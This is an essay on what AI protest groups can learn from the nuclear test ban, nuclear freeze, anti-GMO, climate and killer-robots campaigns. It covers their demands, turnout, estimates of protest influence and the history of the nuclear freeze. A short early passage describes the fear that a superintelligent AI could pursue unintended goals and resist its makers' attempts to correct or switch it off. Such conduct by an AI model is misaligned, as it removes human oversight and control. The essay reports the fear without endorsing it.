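# Lessons for AI activism from the anti-nuclear, climate, anti-GMO and killer-robots campaigns

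## The earlier movements and AI activism today

AI activism is organised public pressure on governments and companies to slow, redirect or stop the development of artificial intelligence. Since 2023 much of it has aimed at frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models and the work of building their successors. The activists borrow heavily from older campaigns, and some came from those campaigns. Frieda Lurken, for example, co-founded the climate group Extinction Rebellion and later Pull the Plug, a British group concerned with AI. *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, in the AI newsletter Transformer, reports that one speaker at a London march in February 2026 compared the present with the dawn of nuclear weapons. A marcher in November instead pointed to the ban on chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, according to Ciudad CCS's *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una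 pausa a la IA*.

### Five earlier movements

The campaign against nuclear tests took off after what organisers call a trigger event, one that quickly shifts public attention or opinion, whether or not the technology in dispute caused it. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific dropped fallout on the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. Over the following years scientists, pacifists and worried parents pressed the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain to stop testing. The three governments observed a moratorium (a halt to an activity for a set time or until a condition is met) from late 1958 until the Soviet Union resumed tests in 1961. In 1963 they signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which outlawed tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, but testing moved underground and the arms race continued.

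The American nuclear freeze campaign of the 1980s had a single demand, which the defence researcher Randall Forsberg drafted in 1980. It called on the United States and the Soviet Union to both halt the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons. Such a freeze leaves existing weapons in place. About a million people rallied in New York in June 1982, and the following year the House of Representatives passed a non-binding resolution in favour. President Reagan opposed the freeze and it never took effect. In 1987 he signed a treaty with the Soviet Union that abolished a whole class of missiles, though historians still disagree about how much the campaign contributed.

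The European fight over genetically modified (GM) crops began in earnest in 1996, when the first shipments of American GM soya arrived. Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth and many local groups wanted the crops out of fields and food. Biotechnology companies, above all Monsanto, opposed them, as did the governments that backed the industry. Much of the activists' work was corporate campaigning, which puts pressure on a company, its customers, staff or investors instead of on a government. Supermarkets dropped GM ingredients from their own brands. From 1998 to 2004 the European Union approved no new GM crops, a de facto moratorium that no law required. European farmers still grow very little GM produce, but farmers in the Americas grow a great deal, some of which feeds European livestock.

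Extinction Rebellion started in Britain in 2018. It wanted the government to declare a climate emergency, cut net greenhouse gas emissions to zero by 2025, and take direction from a citizens' assembly, a group of ordinary people chosen by lot to deliberate on a question. Its members practised civil disobedience, openly breaking the law without violence and accepting arrest to press their cause. Police arrested more than 1,000 people during its London blockades of April 2019. Parliament declared a climate emergency within weeks, and in June the government legislated for net zero by 2050, 25 years later than the group had demanded. Just Stop Oil followed in 2022 with a narrower aim, an end to new British oil and gas licences, and more abrasive tactics. Its members gave up street protest in 2025. By then courts had sent some of them to prison, and a Labour government had come to power promising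 no new licences.

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, launched in 2013. It seeks a treaty against autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human deciding on each attack. Unlike the other movements, it set out to ban a technology before armies used it widely. The United States, Russia and other military powers resisted, and the main talks took place in a United Nations forum that works by consensus, where a few states can block a text that most others want. The campaign won large majorities in the General Assembly, but a decade of talks from 2014 produced no treaty.

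### Why some people fear frontier AI

Developers train a frontier model on enormous amounts of data rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and they cannot fully check what tendencies the training has left in it. A bad tendency in a chatbot is usually a nuisance. The worry is about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. If such a system acted on its own towards a goal its makers had not intended, they might be unable to correct it or switch it off. In *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026), Joseph Miller, who directs PauseAI UK, describes a more immediate worry, that swarms of AI agents could take down power plants or compromise the banking system.

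Nobody knows how likely the worst case is. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, in remarks released by PauseAI (2026), said that most experts put the chance of human extinction between 10 and 50 percent if companies succeed in building superintelligence. That probably overstates expert opinion. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 published researchers and found a median estimate of 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording, even though the question covered permanent disempowerment as well as extinction. But the question did not assume that anyone builds superintelligence, so the figures are not strictly comparable.

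In September 2026, warnings came from inside the AI industry. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, quit Anthropic and said that AI could wipe out humanity in the near future, according to Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future*. IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) reported an Anthropic researcher's estimate of a more than 10 percent chance of extinction within a decade. Foot's article applies the 10 percent to "the end of the decade", which is much sooner. Activists would do well to check which timeframe the researcher meant before quoting the figure.

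Many people reject this view of AI altogether. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) expect AI to spread slowly through the economy, as electricity did, while people keep control of it. Some sceptics described in Foot's article saw the September warnings as a marketing ploy or as brinkmanship between superpowers. Some protesters have doubts too. One man at the February protest, who has a master's degree in computational intelligence, told Transformer he was sceptical that models yet had anything like catastrophic capabilities, but the speed of progress had alarmed him. Others care more about what AI already does. Huck lists companies scraping artists' work without permission, badly paid workers doing the often traumatising work of training models, job losses, and data centres' electricity use.

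### The groups and their demands

PauseAI is the best known of the protest groups. According to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*, the Dutch entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded it in 2023 and took its central idea from an open letter the Future of Life Institute had published that March. The idea is a pause, meaning a temporary halt to training more capable AI models, usually until safety conditions are met. PauseAI's national chapters form a loose federation, except for PauseAI US, which is independent.

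The British chapter's long-term goal, according to *One year of PauseAI UK*, is a treaty that would set up an international agency to decide when developers could safely build more powerful systems. Any sufficiently large group of countries could veto the deployment of a superhuman system. The chapter thinks governments could enforce this because so few companies make the chips. Its street protests have asked for less. The February marchers wanted the heads of the AI companies to say publicly that they support a pause, which PauseAI noted Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had already done in principle. Tech Newsday's *AI safety groups protest in San Francisco, demand development pause* (2026) reports that protesters there the following month, under the banner "Stop the AI Race", called for the leading labs to pause simultaneously. Simultaneity matters because a company that stops alone may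 hand the lead to a rival.

Irreplaceable, a newer American organisation, uses the word "freeze". Climate activists, civil rights leaders and national labour unions launched it in August 2026. The partners on its *National Walkout to Freeze AI* include a nurses' union, the Women's March and the Sunrise Movement, a youth climate group. Few of the partners were founded to work on AI.

Some groups want a ban. Stop AI, founded in 2024, grew out of a "No AGI" hashtag. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Stop AI's founders had wanted to take illegal direct action as part of PauseAI, but PauseAI's leaders refused. Movements often split this way, and the more extreme groups, known as the radical flank, may help or harm the moderates. ControlAI, a British group founded in 2023, lobbies rather than holding demonstrations. According to Transformer,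 its most notable achievement is a statement on extinction risk signed by members of both Houses of Parliament. Parliamentary interest has continued. In September 2026, more than 70 parliamentarians pressed the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back international safeguards on superintelligence, according to IBTimes UK's *Burnham Urged To Back Kill Switch for Superintelligent AI* (2026).

Pull the Plug, by contrast, wants legally binding citizens' assemblies to decide how companies develop AI. Its *Let People Control AI* lists misinformation, surveillance, copyright theft and environmental damage as grievances, but not extinction. The group's members marched with PauseAI's in February, in about equal numbers according to PauseAI UK. This was something of an achievement, because people worried about present harms and people worried about future catastrophe had a history of mutual suspicion.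 But since the two groups want different things, turnout at a joint march is weak evidence of support for a pause.

People who take AI risk seriously disagree about whether a mass movement is a good idea. The older approach was to work inside labs, ministries and think tanks. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* quotes the writer Anton Leicht, who expects a popular movement to fall for crude slogans and unworkable proposals, and to taint moderate organisations by association. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, thinks such critics underestimate the public. One argument for a mass movement is that campaigners have far less money than their opponents. Leading the Future, a network of American political funds that backs pro-AI candidates, started in 2025 with more than $100 million. PauseAI UK runs on about £100,000 a year, and in spring 2026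 it did not know where the next year's funding would come from.

### How many people turn out

Few people attend AI protests, though in London the number has grown quickly. Two people attended the first PauseAI protest in Britain, outside Google DeepMind's office in 2023. By the summer of 2025 a protest could draw a few dozen. On 28 February 2026 a march past the offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google had about 300 people at its peak, and Pull the Plug counted 500 over the whole day, including the discussion afterwards. After the September warnings, Foot reported, tens of thousands signed up to the campaign within days. Signing up takes little effort, and far fewer came to the next big march, on 21 November. Ciudad CCS put the turnout at about 1,000, while Anadolu Ajansı's *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi* reported "hundreds". PauseAI called it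 its largest rally to date. Two weeks later, on 5 December, Extinction Rebellion and Pull the Plug led a march to Downing Street over a wider set of complaints, including data centres. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) again put the turnout in the hundreds.

American crowds have been smaller. The San Francisco march of March 2026 drew nearly 200 people. *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (Torrez, 2026) reported about two dozen protesters outside the technology conference in September. About as many gathered outside OpenAI in October, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026), on a day when Irreplaceable had organised walkouts across 50 cities and campuses.

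PauseAI UK says that attendance at its protests doubles roughly every seven months. Attendance rose faster than that when it went from 300 to 1,000 in under nine months, if the higher November count is right. But a handful of events, some of them shared with other groups, is too little data to establish a growth rate. One scenario in *One year of PauseAI UK* ends with a million people in Westminster and a prime minister forced to open negotiations. Growing from 1,000 to a million would take ten more doublings, or nearly six years at the stated pace, which is a long time for people who think the danger may arrive sooner. The scenario therefore includes a trigger event, a serious but survivable AI catastrophe that brings out millions at once.

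### What it means for a campaign to work

People who argue over whether a protest "worked" often mean different things by the word. A protest may change attention (how much an issue is on people's minds, also called salience), opinion (which side they take), policy (what governments and companies commit to) or the technology itself (what people build, test and use).

Campaigns often succeed by one measure and fail by another. Insulate Britain, whose members blocked major roads in 2021 to demand better-insulated homes, was unpopular with the public and said itself that its direct action had failed. Yet according to Social Change Lab's research, as reported by Transformer, the protests greatly raised the profile of home insulation, after which more moderate groups won real changes in policy. The test ban treaty was a policy success but did little to slow the building of warheads. European campaigners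 kept GM crops out of most of the continent's fields, but the technology flourished elsewhere. Policy gains can also be reversed, as when President Trump rescinded President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which insiders had worked for.

A campaign's counterfactual influence is how much more likely it made an outcome, and this is hard to measure even when the timing suggests that the campaign worked. In August 2025 PauseAI UK published a letter, signed by more than 60 politicians, which criticised Google DeepMind for breaking its safety commitments. The company had not given the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, access to Gemini 2.5 Pro before release. A couple of months later the institute got early access to the next model, Gemini 3 Pro. The letter may have helped, but Google may have intended to provide the access anyway, and the timing alone is not enough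 to tell.

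## Judging whether a past movement is a fair comparison

Someone who compares AI with nuclear weapons will probably want a treaty, while someone who compares it with GM crops may prefer to pressure the companies' customers. Harrison (2023), in *Efficacy of AI Activism*, suggested a more disciplined way to choose than picking whichever comparison ended well, and then estimated how much protest had mattered in the past. The essay came out of a summer research project. Harrison had taken part in several AI protests and discloses this at the start.

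### Drivers and motives

Harrison asks two sets of questions about a technology. The first concerns its drivers: who develops it, what scientific, strategic and commercial value it has, how much its makers can spend on lobbying, and whether ordinary people would lose anything if it were restrained. The second concerns people's motives for restraining it: whether the harm they fear is present or future, whether it would be catastrophic, whether a "warning shot" has already shown the danger, and whether the public benefits much from the technology.

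These questions help rule out bad comparisons, such as the one critics sometimes make when they call PauseAI's members neo-Luddites. The Luddites were English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s to defend their own livelihoods, and few PauseAI protesters are defending theirs. The protesters' motives are closer to those of people who marched against nuclear weapons, although AI has not caused anything comparable to Hiroshima. Harrison suspects that motives matter less than drivers.

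The framework leaves out whether the protesters were right, so a campaigner who thinks GM crops are safe can still learn from the people who fought them. But this may hide an important difference between movements, since one that most scientists support presumably has an easier time with governments.

### What the estimates mean

Harrison applied the framework to six technologies and estimated how much difference protest made. The essay defines protest broadly enough to include open letters and other public advocacy.

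| Outcome | How much protest raised its probability (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Britain's tighter climate policies of 2019 | 40–70 |
| Cancellation of SCoPEx, a geoengineering experiment | 30–60 |
| Europe's de facto moratorium on GM crops | 30–50 |
| Reagan's shift on arms control | 20–40 |
| Cancellation of SPICE, another geoengineering experiment | 10–30 |
| Germany's exit from nuclear power | 10–30 |
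| National bans on ozone-damaging CFCs in the late 1970s | 5–25 |
| The nuclear treaties that followed Reagan's shift | 5–15 |
| Kazakhstan's surrender of its nuclear weapons | 5–15 |
| Sweden's decision not to build a bomb | 1–15 |
| Stricter international rules on CFCs from 1990 | 1–10 |

Each figure is the probability of the outcome with protests minus its probability without them. If Europe had a 70 percent chance of a GM moratorium with protests and a 30 percent chance without them, the protests' influence was 40 percentage points. Harrison originally subtracted the probability without protests from 100 percent. Harrison changed the definition after a commenter, Jobst Heitzig, pointed out that this method overstated the influence of protest by an unknown amount, because an event that happened was not necessarily certain to happen.

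A campaigner would want to know how likely an outcome was before the protest, as well as how many percentage points the protest added. A rise from 5 to 15 percent and a rise from 85 to 95 percent both count as ten points, but in the first case protest tripled the chance of something unlikely, while in the second it raised the chance of something that would probably have happened anyway.

The ranges are Harrison's own judgement and do not come from a statistical model. Two geoengineering cases, both concerned with cooling the planet by putting reflective particles in the stratosphere, show how Harrison chose them. Swedish environmental groups and the Saami Council, an indigenous organisation, published a letter against a test flight for Harvard's SCoPEx, and about a month later the project's advisory committee put the flight on hold. Harrison inferred from the timing that the letter was probably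 the main reason. SPICE got a lower range because its lead scientist blamed a conflict of interest over a patent. These inferences are sensible, but timing is weak evidence, as with the parliamentarians' letter to Google DeepMind.

Harrison spent only two to four hours on most of the cases and warns of possible misreadings. The exception is GM crops, which Harrison had studied in depth for a separate essay. The 30–50 range for the moratorium therefore deserves more trust than the 20–40 range for Reagan, though both are one person's opinion.

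### How the choice of cases affects the answer

A bigger problem is that Harrison looked for technologies that were restrained and where protest might have contributed. Campaigns that achieved nothing are missing from the list, and even the examples the essay considers and sets aside, such as an American supersonic airliner that lost its funding in 1971, are mostly projects that were stopped.

Suppose 50 movements tried to stop a technology and five succeeded. A researcher who studied only those five might correctly find that protest mattered in every one, but a campaigner who read the study would not learn that nine movements in ten had failed. Harrison's cases can show that protest sometimes helps to restrain a technology that powerful interests want, but not how often. The cases omit both autonomous weapons, where a decade of talks produced no treaty, and the nuclear test ban, so the omissions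 are not all failures.

There may also be some bias in the other direction. Once people have abandoned a technology, it tends to look as if it was never going to work, and they forget that anyone fought it. Another commenter suggested that successful protests also end sooner than failed ones, which can last for years, and Harrison agreed that this could make the failures easier to remember. A fairer sample would start from a list of technologies that provoked protest, compiled before anyone checked what became of them.

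### Do general-purpose technologies always spread?

Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and now runs Microsoft AI, is much less hopeful about restraint. AI is a general-purpose technology, one that spreads through the whole economy and leads to further inventions, as electricity did. In *The Coming Wave*, Bhaskar and Suleyman argue that "the default" is for such technologies to become cheaper and more useful until they are part of ordinary life. Brad Worley's review of the book notes that Suleyman counts 24 earlier examples, all of which spread around the world. The Ottoman Empire tried to hold back the printing press, and Japan's shoguns shut out foreign technology for almost 300 years, but both eventually gave way. Harrison quotes Suleyman as saying that even slowing down is not an option.

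The book is less fatalistic than that suggests. In *FROM THE PAGE*, an extract from it, Suleyman (2025) defines "containment" as the ability to control, limit or if necessary shut down a technology. His ten-part programme for containing AI includes treaties, social movements and using choke points in the supply chain to buy time. Worley thinks most of this is unattainable, and says Suleyman more or less admits it.

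Harrison's first reply is that a technology that eventually spreads may still be delayed for a long time. The Ottomans waited almost three centuries to sanction printing in their own language (Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin 2010, *The Political Economy of Mass Printing*). AI activists would settle for a much shorter delay, and Harrison thinks even a short pause might be vital.

The second reply is that the forces driving a technology matter more than its type. Individual tinkerers developed many earlier general-purpose technologies, but a handful of very rich companies are building frontier AI while the United States and China compete. The Ottomans offer some support for this, since they adopted firearms readily but resisted the press. *Guns and Books* attributes the difference to how each affected the ruler. Guns brought in revenue and made revolt less attractive, while printing made revolt more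 likely and threatened the religious authorities who gave the ruler legitimacy.

AI activists should find this example uncomfortable, though. Most governments probably see AI as more like the gun than the press, since it promises both wealth and military power. The ruler also kept printing out without any protest movement, and only from one empire while the rest of Europe printed, whereas PauseAI wants a halt everywhere. Harrison gives good reasons to doubt the comparison with electricity, but the drivers that set AI apart could well make it harder to restrain. A few large companies are easier to regulate than thousands of tinkerers, but they also have the money to fight regulation.

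### Profit and national rivalry together

Mikhail Samin argued in a comment on Harrison's essay that none of the restrained technologies had companies behind it that might spend tens of billions of dollars on lobbying, and that policymakers saw none of them as uniquely important for national competitiveness. He thought AI had more in common with the railways, and that activists could easily learn the wrong lessons from GM crops and nuclear power.

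Harrison answered that companies' actual spending matters more than what they could spend, and that large sums had been at stake before. A 2010 German law extending the life of nuclear plants was worth about €73 billion in extra profit, and Germany closed the plants anyway. Reagan's advisers also had security objections to arms control. But Harrison conceded that AI may be more strategically important than any of the precedents. Harrison's view that AI lobbying was still modest should carry little weight now, because it dates from 2023, when Harrison put OpenAI's value at about $30 billion and Anthropic's at about $5 billion.

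The rivalry continues. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* says many American policymakers see a contest that the first to reach something like AGI will win. NIPP (2026), an American defence think tank, calls it a category error to treat AI as a weapon that governments can count and cap. It also argues that a slowdown elsewhere would benefit China, which is behind in the most advanced models and chips.

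A government might still want to stop out of self-interest. In the model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a moratorium on superintelligence serves a state's own interest once the harm from losing control of AI is large enough relative to the gains from winning. Cutting CFCs was similarly in the United States' interest. By the figures Harrison cites, acting alone would have cost the country $21 billion and brought it about $3.5 trillion in benefits, largely from avoided skin cancer deaths. The case for an AI moratorium is harder to make because governments disagree about whether anyone will lose control of AI at all, whereas they could estimate skin cancers.

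### Using a comparison that does not fit

A comparison can be useful even if it fits badly. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that drew lessons for AI from nuclear history. The writers generally accepted that AI differs greatly from nuclear technology: it is general-purpose, private companies lead its development, outsiders struggle to monitor software, and there is no agreement about the risk like the one that followed Hiroshima. Hatz found that many of the works used the comparison in ways that did not require the two to be closely alike.

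Some writers borrowed concepts from nuclear history, such as deterrence. Under one proposal, rival states might refrain from racing to build superintelligence because each could sabotage the other's project. Others looked for mistakes to avoid. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy, and the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. An AI treaty that locked in one country's lead could be rejected for the same reason. Writers also used the comparison to make bold ideas respectable, since statesmen once seriously discussed handing all dangerous nuclear work to an international body.

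Hatz's review has its own selection problem, because it left out works that discussed the analogy without engaging closely with a nuclear case, or that made no recommendations for AI. It would probably have excluded an article that simply dismissed the comparison, so it is unsurprising that most of the included works found the comparison useful. The review also covers treaties and institutions much more than protest.

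### Five movements scored against AI

The table below applies a version of Harrison's framework and adds a row on how easily outsiders can check compliance. "Close" means the technology resembled AI in 2026 on that feature, and "far" means it did not. The scores are judgements, and readers may reasonably dispute some of them.

*Notes from the other existential risk*, an essay by a climate campaigner, points out that billions of people emit greenhouse gases while only a handful of labs build frontier AI, which may make AI the easier problem. But the campaigner thinks AI's large benefits make restraint much harder to argue for. The essay also mentions a 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Many people read it as a warning shot, while others dismissed it as a test with the guardrails deliberately turned off.

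CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes Anthropic as saying that labs in several countries would each have to verify that the others had stopped. The checks used for the 1987 missile treaty took decades to build. Chips are easier to track than software, so several works in Hatz's review concentrate on them.

| Feature, and AI in 2026 | Test ban | Nuclear freeze | GM crops | Fossil fuels | Autonomous weapons |
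|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builders: a few private companies | Far: governments ran the tests | Far: governments ordered every weapon | Close: a few large companies led | Partial: large companies, but billions of emitters | Partial: companies build, armies decide |
| Profit: enormous sums at stake | Far: tests had no market | Partial: contractors profited, but only from governments | Partial: lucrative, but within one industry | Close: huge profits and a strong lobby | Partial: a market limited mostly to armies |
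| Strategic value: states fear losing a race | Close: the superpowers were competing | Close: the superpowers were competing | Far: little military use | Partial: energy matters to security, but cutting emissions arms no rival | Close: armies fear falling behind |
| Feared harm: a future catastrophe, much disputed | Partial: fallout was already harming people | Close: a future nuclear war | Partial: future harm, rarely catastrophe | Partial: future catastrophe, but a scientific consensus | Partial: future harm, usually short of extinction |
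| Warning events: alarming incidents, no disaster | Far: the 1954 test had killed a fisherman | Far: Hiroshima and Nagasaki | Close: no GM disaster | Far: repeated floods and heatwaves | Close: no defining disaster |
| Public benefit: large, with many everyday users | Far: no everyday use | Far: no everyday use | Far: shoppers gained little | Close: daily life depends on them | Far: no everyday use |
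| Checking compliance: hard, though chips help | Far: instruments abroad detected atmospheric tests | Partial: satellites saw missiles, but not inside factories | Far: laboratories can test crops | Far: fuel sales leave records | Close: software can determine how autonomous a weapon is |

No movement scores "close" on both profit and strategic value, which is Samin's objection. Fossil fuels, the freeze and autonomous weapons come equally near, with "close" on one and "partial" on the other. Autonomous weapons have the most "close" scores, three out of seven, but that campaign still has no treaty. Because one feature can outweigh the rest, it is better to ask what made a particular tactic work and look at that row than to add up the scores. For example, European supermarkets could drop GM ingredients partly because their customers lost almost nothing. Monsanto's resemblance to an AI company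 doesn't help much in judging whether that tactic would work against AI, because many people would miss their chatbot.

The scores will also go out of date. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, along with Elon Musk, called for AI to slow down, as Gulf News' *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree* (2026) reported. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026), however, found the industry split. A serious accident would immediately change the row on warning events. Hatz suspects the most relevant comparison may change faster than researchers can study it.

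## Choosing a demand: the nuclear freeze

American AI activists have borrowed from the nuclear freeze campaign, including its name. It is easy to see why, since the campaign drew about a million people to New York in support of a demand that fits into one sentence. Randall Forsberg, then a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote that sentence. In 1979 several peace groups wanted the United States to stop making and deploying nuclear weapons, whatever the Soviet Union did. According to the historian Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, Forsberg told them that if they asked the same of both countries, "the great majority of the American people would completely agree with you".

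### From a booklet to a million marchers

Forsberg published her *Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race* in April 1980. In four dry pages she proposed that both superpowers stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, along with the missiles and new aircraft designed mainly to carry them. She considered the two arsenals roughly equal, so neither side would lose by stopping, and deep cuts could follow.

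She also wrote that most people avoided campaigns against a single weapon because these involved technical arguments about numbers and asked the United States to act alone. She thought this had kept earlier campaigns small. Time's *Thinking About The Unthinkable* quoted her as saying the goal "had to be simple, effective and bilateral".

Hardly anyone noticed the booklet at first. Then Randy Kehler, who had gone to prison for resisting the Vietnam draft, and other activists in western Massachusetts put the freeze on the ballot in three state senate districts. A yes vote told state officials to back a resolution urging the White House to propose a freeze to Moscow. In November 1980, 59 percent voted yes, in districts that Reagan carried the same day. Cortright (2022), in *Nuclear Anxieties, Then and Now*, notes that the measure also called for moving money from nuclear weapons to civilian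 uses, so the 59 percent were not voting on the freeze alone.

Although the vote was indirect, it gave local volunteers something to do and a result to show other towns. Groups formed in hundreds of places, and in March 1981 activists meeting at Georgetown University founded a national campaign with few staff and a loose structure. In 1982 the freeze was on the ballot in ten states and the District of Columbia, and it passed everywhere except Arizona. Lovely (2026) says in *Freeze AI!*, an article in The Nation, that the referendums covered roughly a third of the American electorate. Far fewer people voted; Cortright, writing for the Kroc Institute, puts the number at more than 18 million, with 60 percent in favour. That was lower than the 70 percent or more who supported the freeze in polls at the time, perhaps because the White House had campaigned hard in those states.

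The largest rally took place in New York's Central Park on 12 June 1982. The usual estimate is a million people, though a photo caption in Cortright's article gives 750,000. By then the movement reached well beyond the peace groups. Twenty-five of the largest trade unions and hundreds of professional organisations endorsed the freeze.

Cortright considers religious groups the freeze's most important supporters. The National Council of Churches and most big Protestant denominations backed it, which made it hard to portray as a fringe cause. The Catholic bishops never endorsed the campaign by name, but in a 1983 pastoral letter they used nearly the same words as Forsberg, calling for "immediate bilateral agreements to halt the testing, production and deployment" of new nuclear weapons.

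Reagan also helped the movement, unintentionally. His officials talked of fighting and surviving a nuclear war, and one said that everybody would make it "if there are enough shovels to go around". In a Gallup poll of September 1981, 70 percent of Americans thought nuclear war a real possibility. It is hard to say how far the movement would have got under a more reassuring president. But the Massachusetts vote took place before Reagan took office, so the demand had some appeal of its own.

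### Why the wording worked

The easiest objection to a peace campaign during the Cold War was that it would disarm only one side, but that objection was hard to make against Forsberg's demand for a freeze. Henry Maar, whose history of the movement Cortright reviewed, calls the freeze "at once both conservative and radical". It did not require either country to give up weapons alone, but it would have ended the whole arms race.

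The freeze demand was also easy to repeat. Common Dreams' *Framing Matters* (2012) summarizes it as "We stop where we are -- together." A volunteer could explain that on a doorstep without knowing the range of any missile. Because the demand was the same everywhere, about 800 town meetings, 29 cities and 17 state legislatures could all endorse one proposal. Extinction Rebellion had three demands, which asked its supporters to agree to more.

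The obvious objection was that the Soviets would cheat. Forsberg answered that a complete freeze would be easier to check than a partial one. In *Bilateral nuclear-weapon freeze*, an article for Scientific American, she argued that testing, production and deployment all had to stop so that satellites and inspectors could check compliance. If a treaty allows each side 200 missiles of some type, somebody has to count them and tell permitted repairs from forbidden improvements, whereas if it allows no new missiles, one test flight is proof of a violation. Forsberg made an exception for facilities that maintained ageing weapons, and these facilities would need special safeguards.

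The Texas Observer (1982) reported that satellites, radar and seismic sensors could verify much of a freeze, but an arms control specialist at the University of Texas had doubts about verifying a halt in warhead production. The Federation of American Scientists' *Verifying a Model Freeze* argued, in effect, that the checks did not have to be perfect, because a few hidden warheads would hardly change the balance when tens of thousands already existed, and a country caught cheating would face a renewed arms race.

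### The votes in Congress

The House of Representatives rejected a freeze resolution in August 1982, by 204 votes to 202. In May 1983, after the midterm elections, it passed one by 278 to 149. The Senate set a freeze proposal aside that October.

The House vote achieved less than one might expect from the margin. The resolution was not binding, and amendments had made its meaning unclear. Later the same month the House released money for the MX, a new long-range missile that a freeze would have stopped, so representatives could evidently vote for both the freeze and the missile.

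According to Cortright, the freeze campaign planned to spend several years building support in congressional districts before going to Congress. But sympathetic members introduced their own resolutions sooner, and the activists felt they had to go along. A popular demand is hard for a campaign to control, because any legislator can put it into a bill. AI activists may soon have the same problem. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced legislation to ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development, only weeks after Irreplaceable launched.

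### The backlash

Reagan suggested in 1982 that foreign agents had helped stir up the movement. The FBI investigated and said in 1983 that it did not believe the Soviet Union directly controlled or manipulated the campaign. But Soviet leaders publicly supported a freeze, which kept the accusation alive. Decades later, a Hudson Institute article still described the freeze as a Soviet proposal. The campaign was accused of helping the Soviet Union even though it had asked both sides to stop.

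Other critics thought the activists were sincere but the idea was bad. The Heritage Foundation's *The Hard Facts the Nuclear Freeze Ignores* called it "a false answer to the very real problems of nuclear weapons", and the conservative columnist Charles Krauthammer called it "an idea of unmatched strategic vacuity". Much of the strategic argument was about whether the two sides were equal. By 1982 the Soviet Union had deployed hundreds of medium-range missiles that could reach western Europe, and NATO had yet to deploy the missiles it planned in response. A freeze would have preserved this advantage, and critics doubted that Moscow would then bargain it away. Forsberg thought the next generation of weapons was the greater danger. If each side could destroy the other's missiles on the ground, each would be tempted to launch at the first warning, which might be false.

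Maar found in the archives that the Reagan White House had set up a group, chaired by the national security official Robert McFarlane, to counter the freeze. Reagan also backed a rival Senate resolution, which called for a freeze at "equal and sharply reduced" levels. This let senators support something called a freeze while the United States went on building nuclear weapons.

In March 1983, Reagan proposed a system to shoot down incoming missiles, the Strategic Defense Initiative. Historians disagree about how much the freeze campaign influenced the proposal. The plan gave people who feared nuclear war another simple idea to support, one that did not depend on trusting the Soviets. In January 1984 Reagan told Congress that "a nuclear war cannot be won, and must never be fought". He won re-election that November against Walter Mondale, who had endorsed the freeze, and the freeze campaign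 lost momentum.

### Did it change policy?

No government ever enacted the freeze, but Cortright, Wittner and Maar all argue some version of the claim that the movement pushed Reagan towards arms control. Wittner goes furthest. According to the Wilson Center's *Confronting the Bomb*, he regards public opinion as the critical factor in governments' decisions to limit or give up nuclear weapons over some 60 years.

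The best evidence that the movement influenced Reagan is that he softened his language and offered talks before Mikhail Gorbachev, who is often given the credit, came to power in 1985. Maar also quotes internal memos in which Reagan's advisers worried about "the grassroots strength of the nuclear freeze issue". The memos strengthen the argument from timing because they show that policymakers had noticed the movement and felt they had to respond.

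However, Cortright concedes that the early talks were fruitless. The 1987 missile treaty came only after Gorbachev took over, so the movement may help explain why Reagan agreed to negotiate, but not why he reached a deal. Some of the pressure to negotiate also came from outside the freeze campaign. In a passage quoted by the History News Network, Reagan recalled that his secretary of state wanted early talks partly because of growing support in Europe for unilateral disarmament. Reagan committed himself to negotiating in May 1981, when the national freeze campaign was two months old. The European pressure counts against the view that only a two-sided demand can move a government.

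Supporters of the arms build-up argue that it helped end the Cold War. George Bush, as quoted by ZNetwork, said the Cold War would still be going on if the country had listened to "all those nuclear freezers". Supporters can also point to the 1987 treaty, which abolished both the Soviet missiles and the new ones that NATO had deployed from late 1983 despite huge protests. Under a freeze in 1982, NATO would have had no such missiles to trade. Gorbachev may have wanted a deal anyway to help the Soviet economy, but the freeze's supporters cannot prove it.

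Some on the left thought politicians had co-opted the movement. Democrats took over its slogan and gave it a resolution with no effect, while Reagan took over its language. Cortright replies that disarmament campaigners went on to win real restraints. A parallel campaign helped reduce the planned MX force from 200 missiles to 50, and in 1992 Congress cut off money for nuclear tests. It is a fair reply, but these results in Congress came from narrow demands about one missile and one kind of spending, not from the broad demand that drew the crowds. Forsberg had thought the public avoided such narrow campaigns.

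Cortright spent the 1980s working for disarmament, so he is not a neutral judge. Still, the movement probably contributed to Reagan's change of tone and his willingness to talk. Its contribution to the treaties is much less certain. Harrison likewise estimates that protest contributed more to the shift than to the treaties.

### "Freeze AI"

In an article published on 25 September 2026, Lovely recommends the freeze as a model for stopping what he calls the "Obsoleting Project", the race to replace people with machines. He thinks the freeze was a strong demand because it was simple, ambitious and bilateral, and he admires how it united retired admirals with pacifists, and trade unions with people who wanted a balanced budget.

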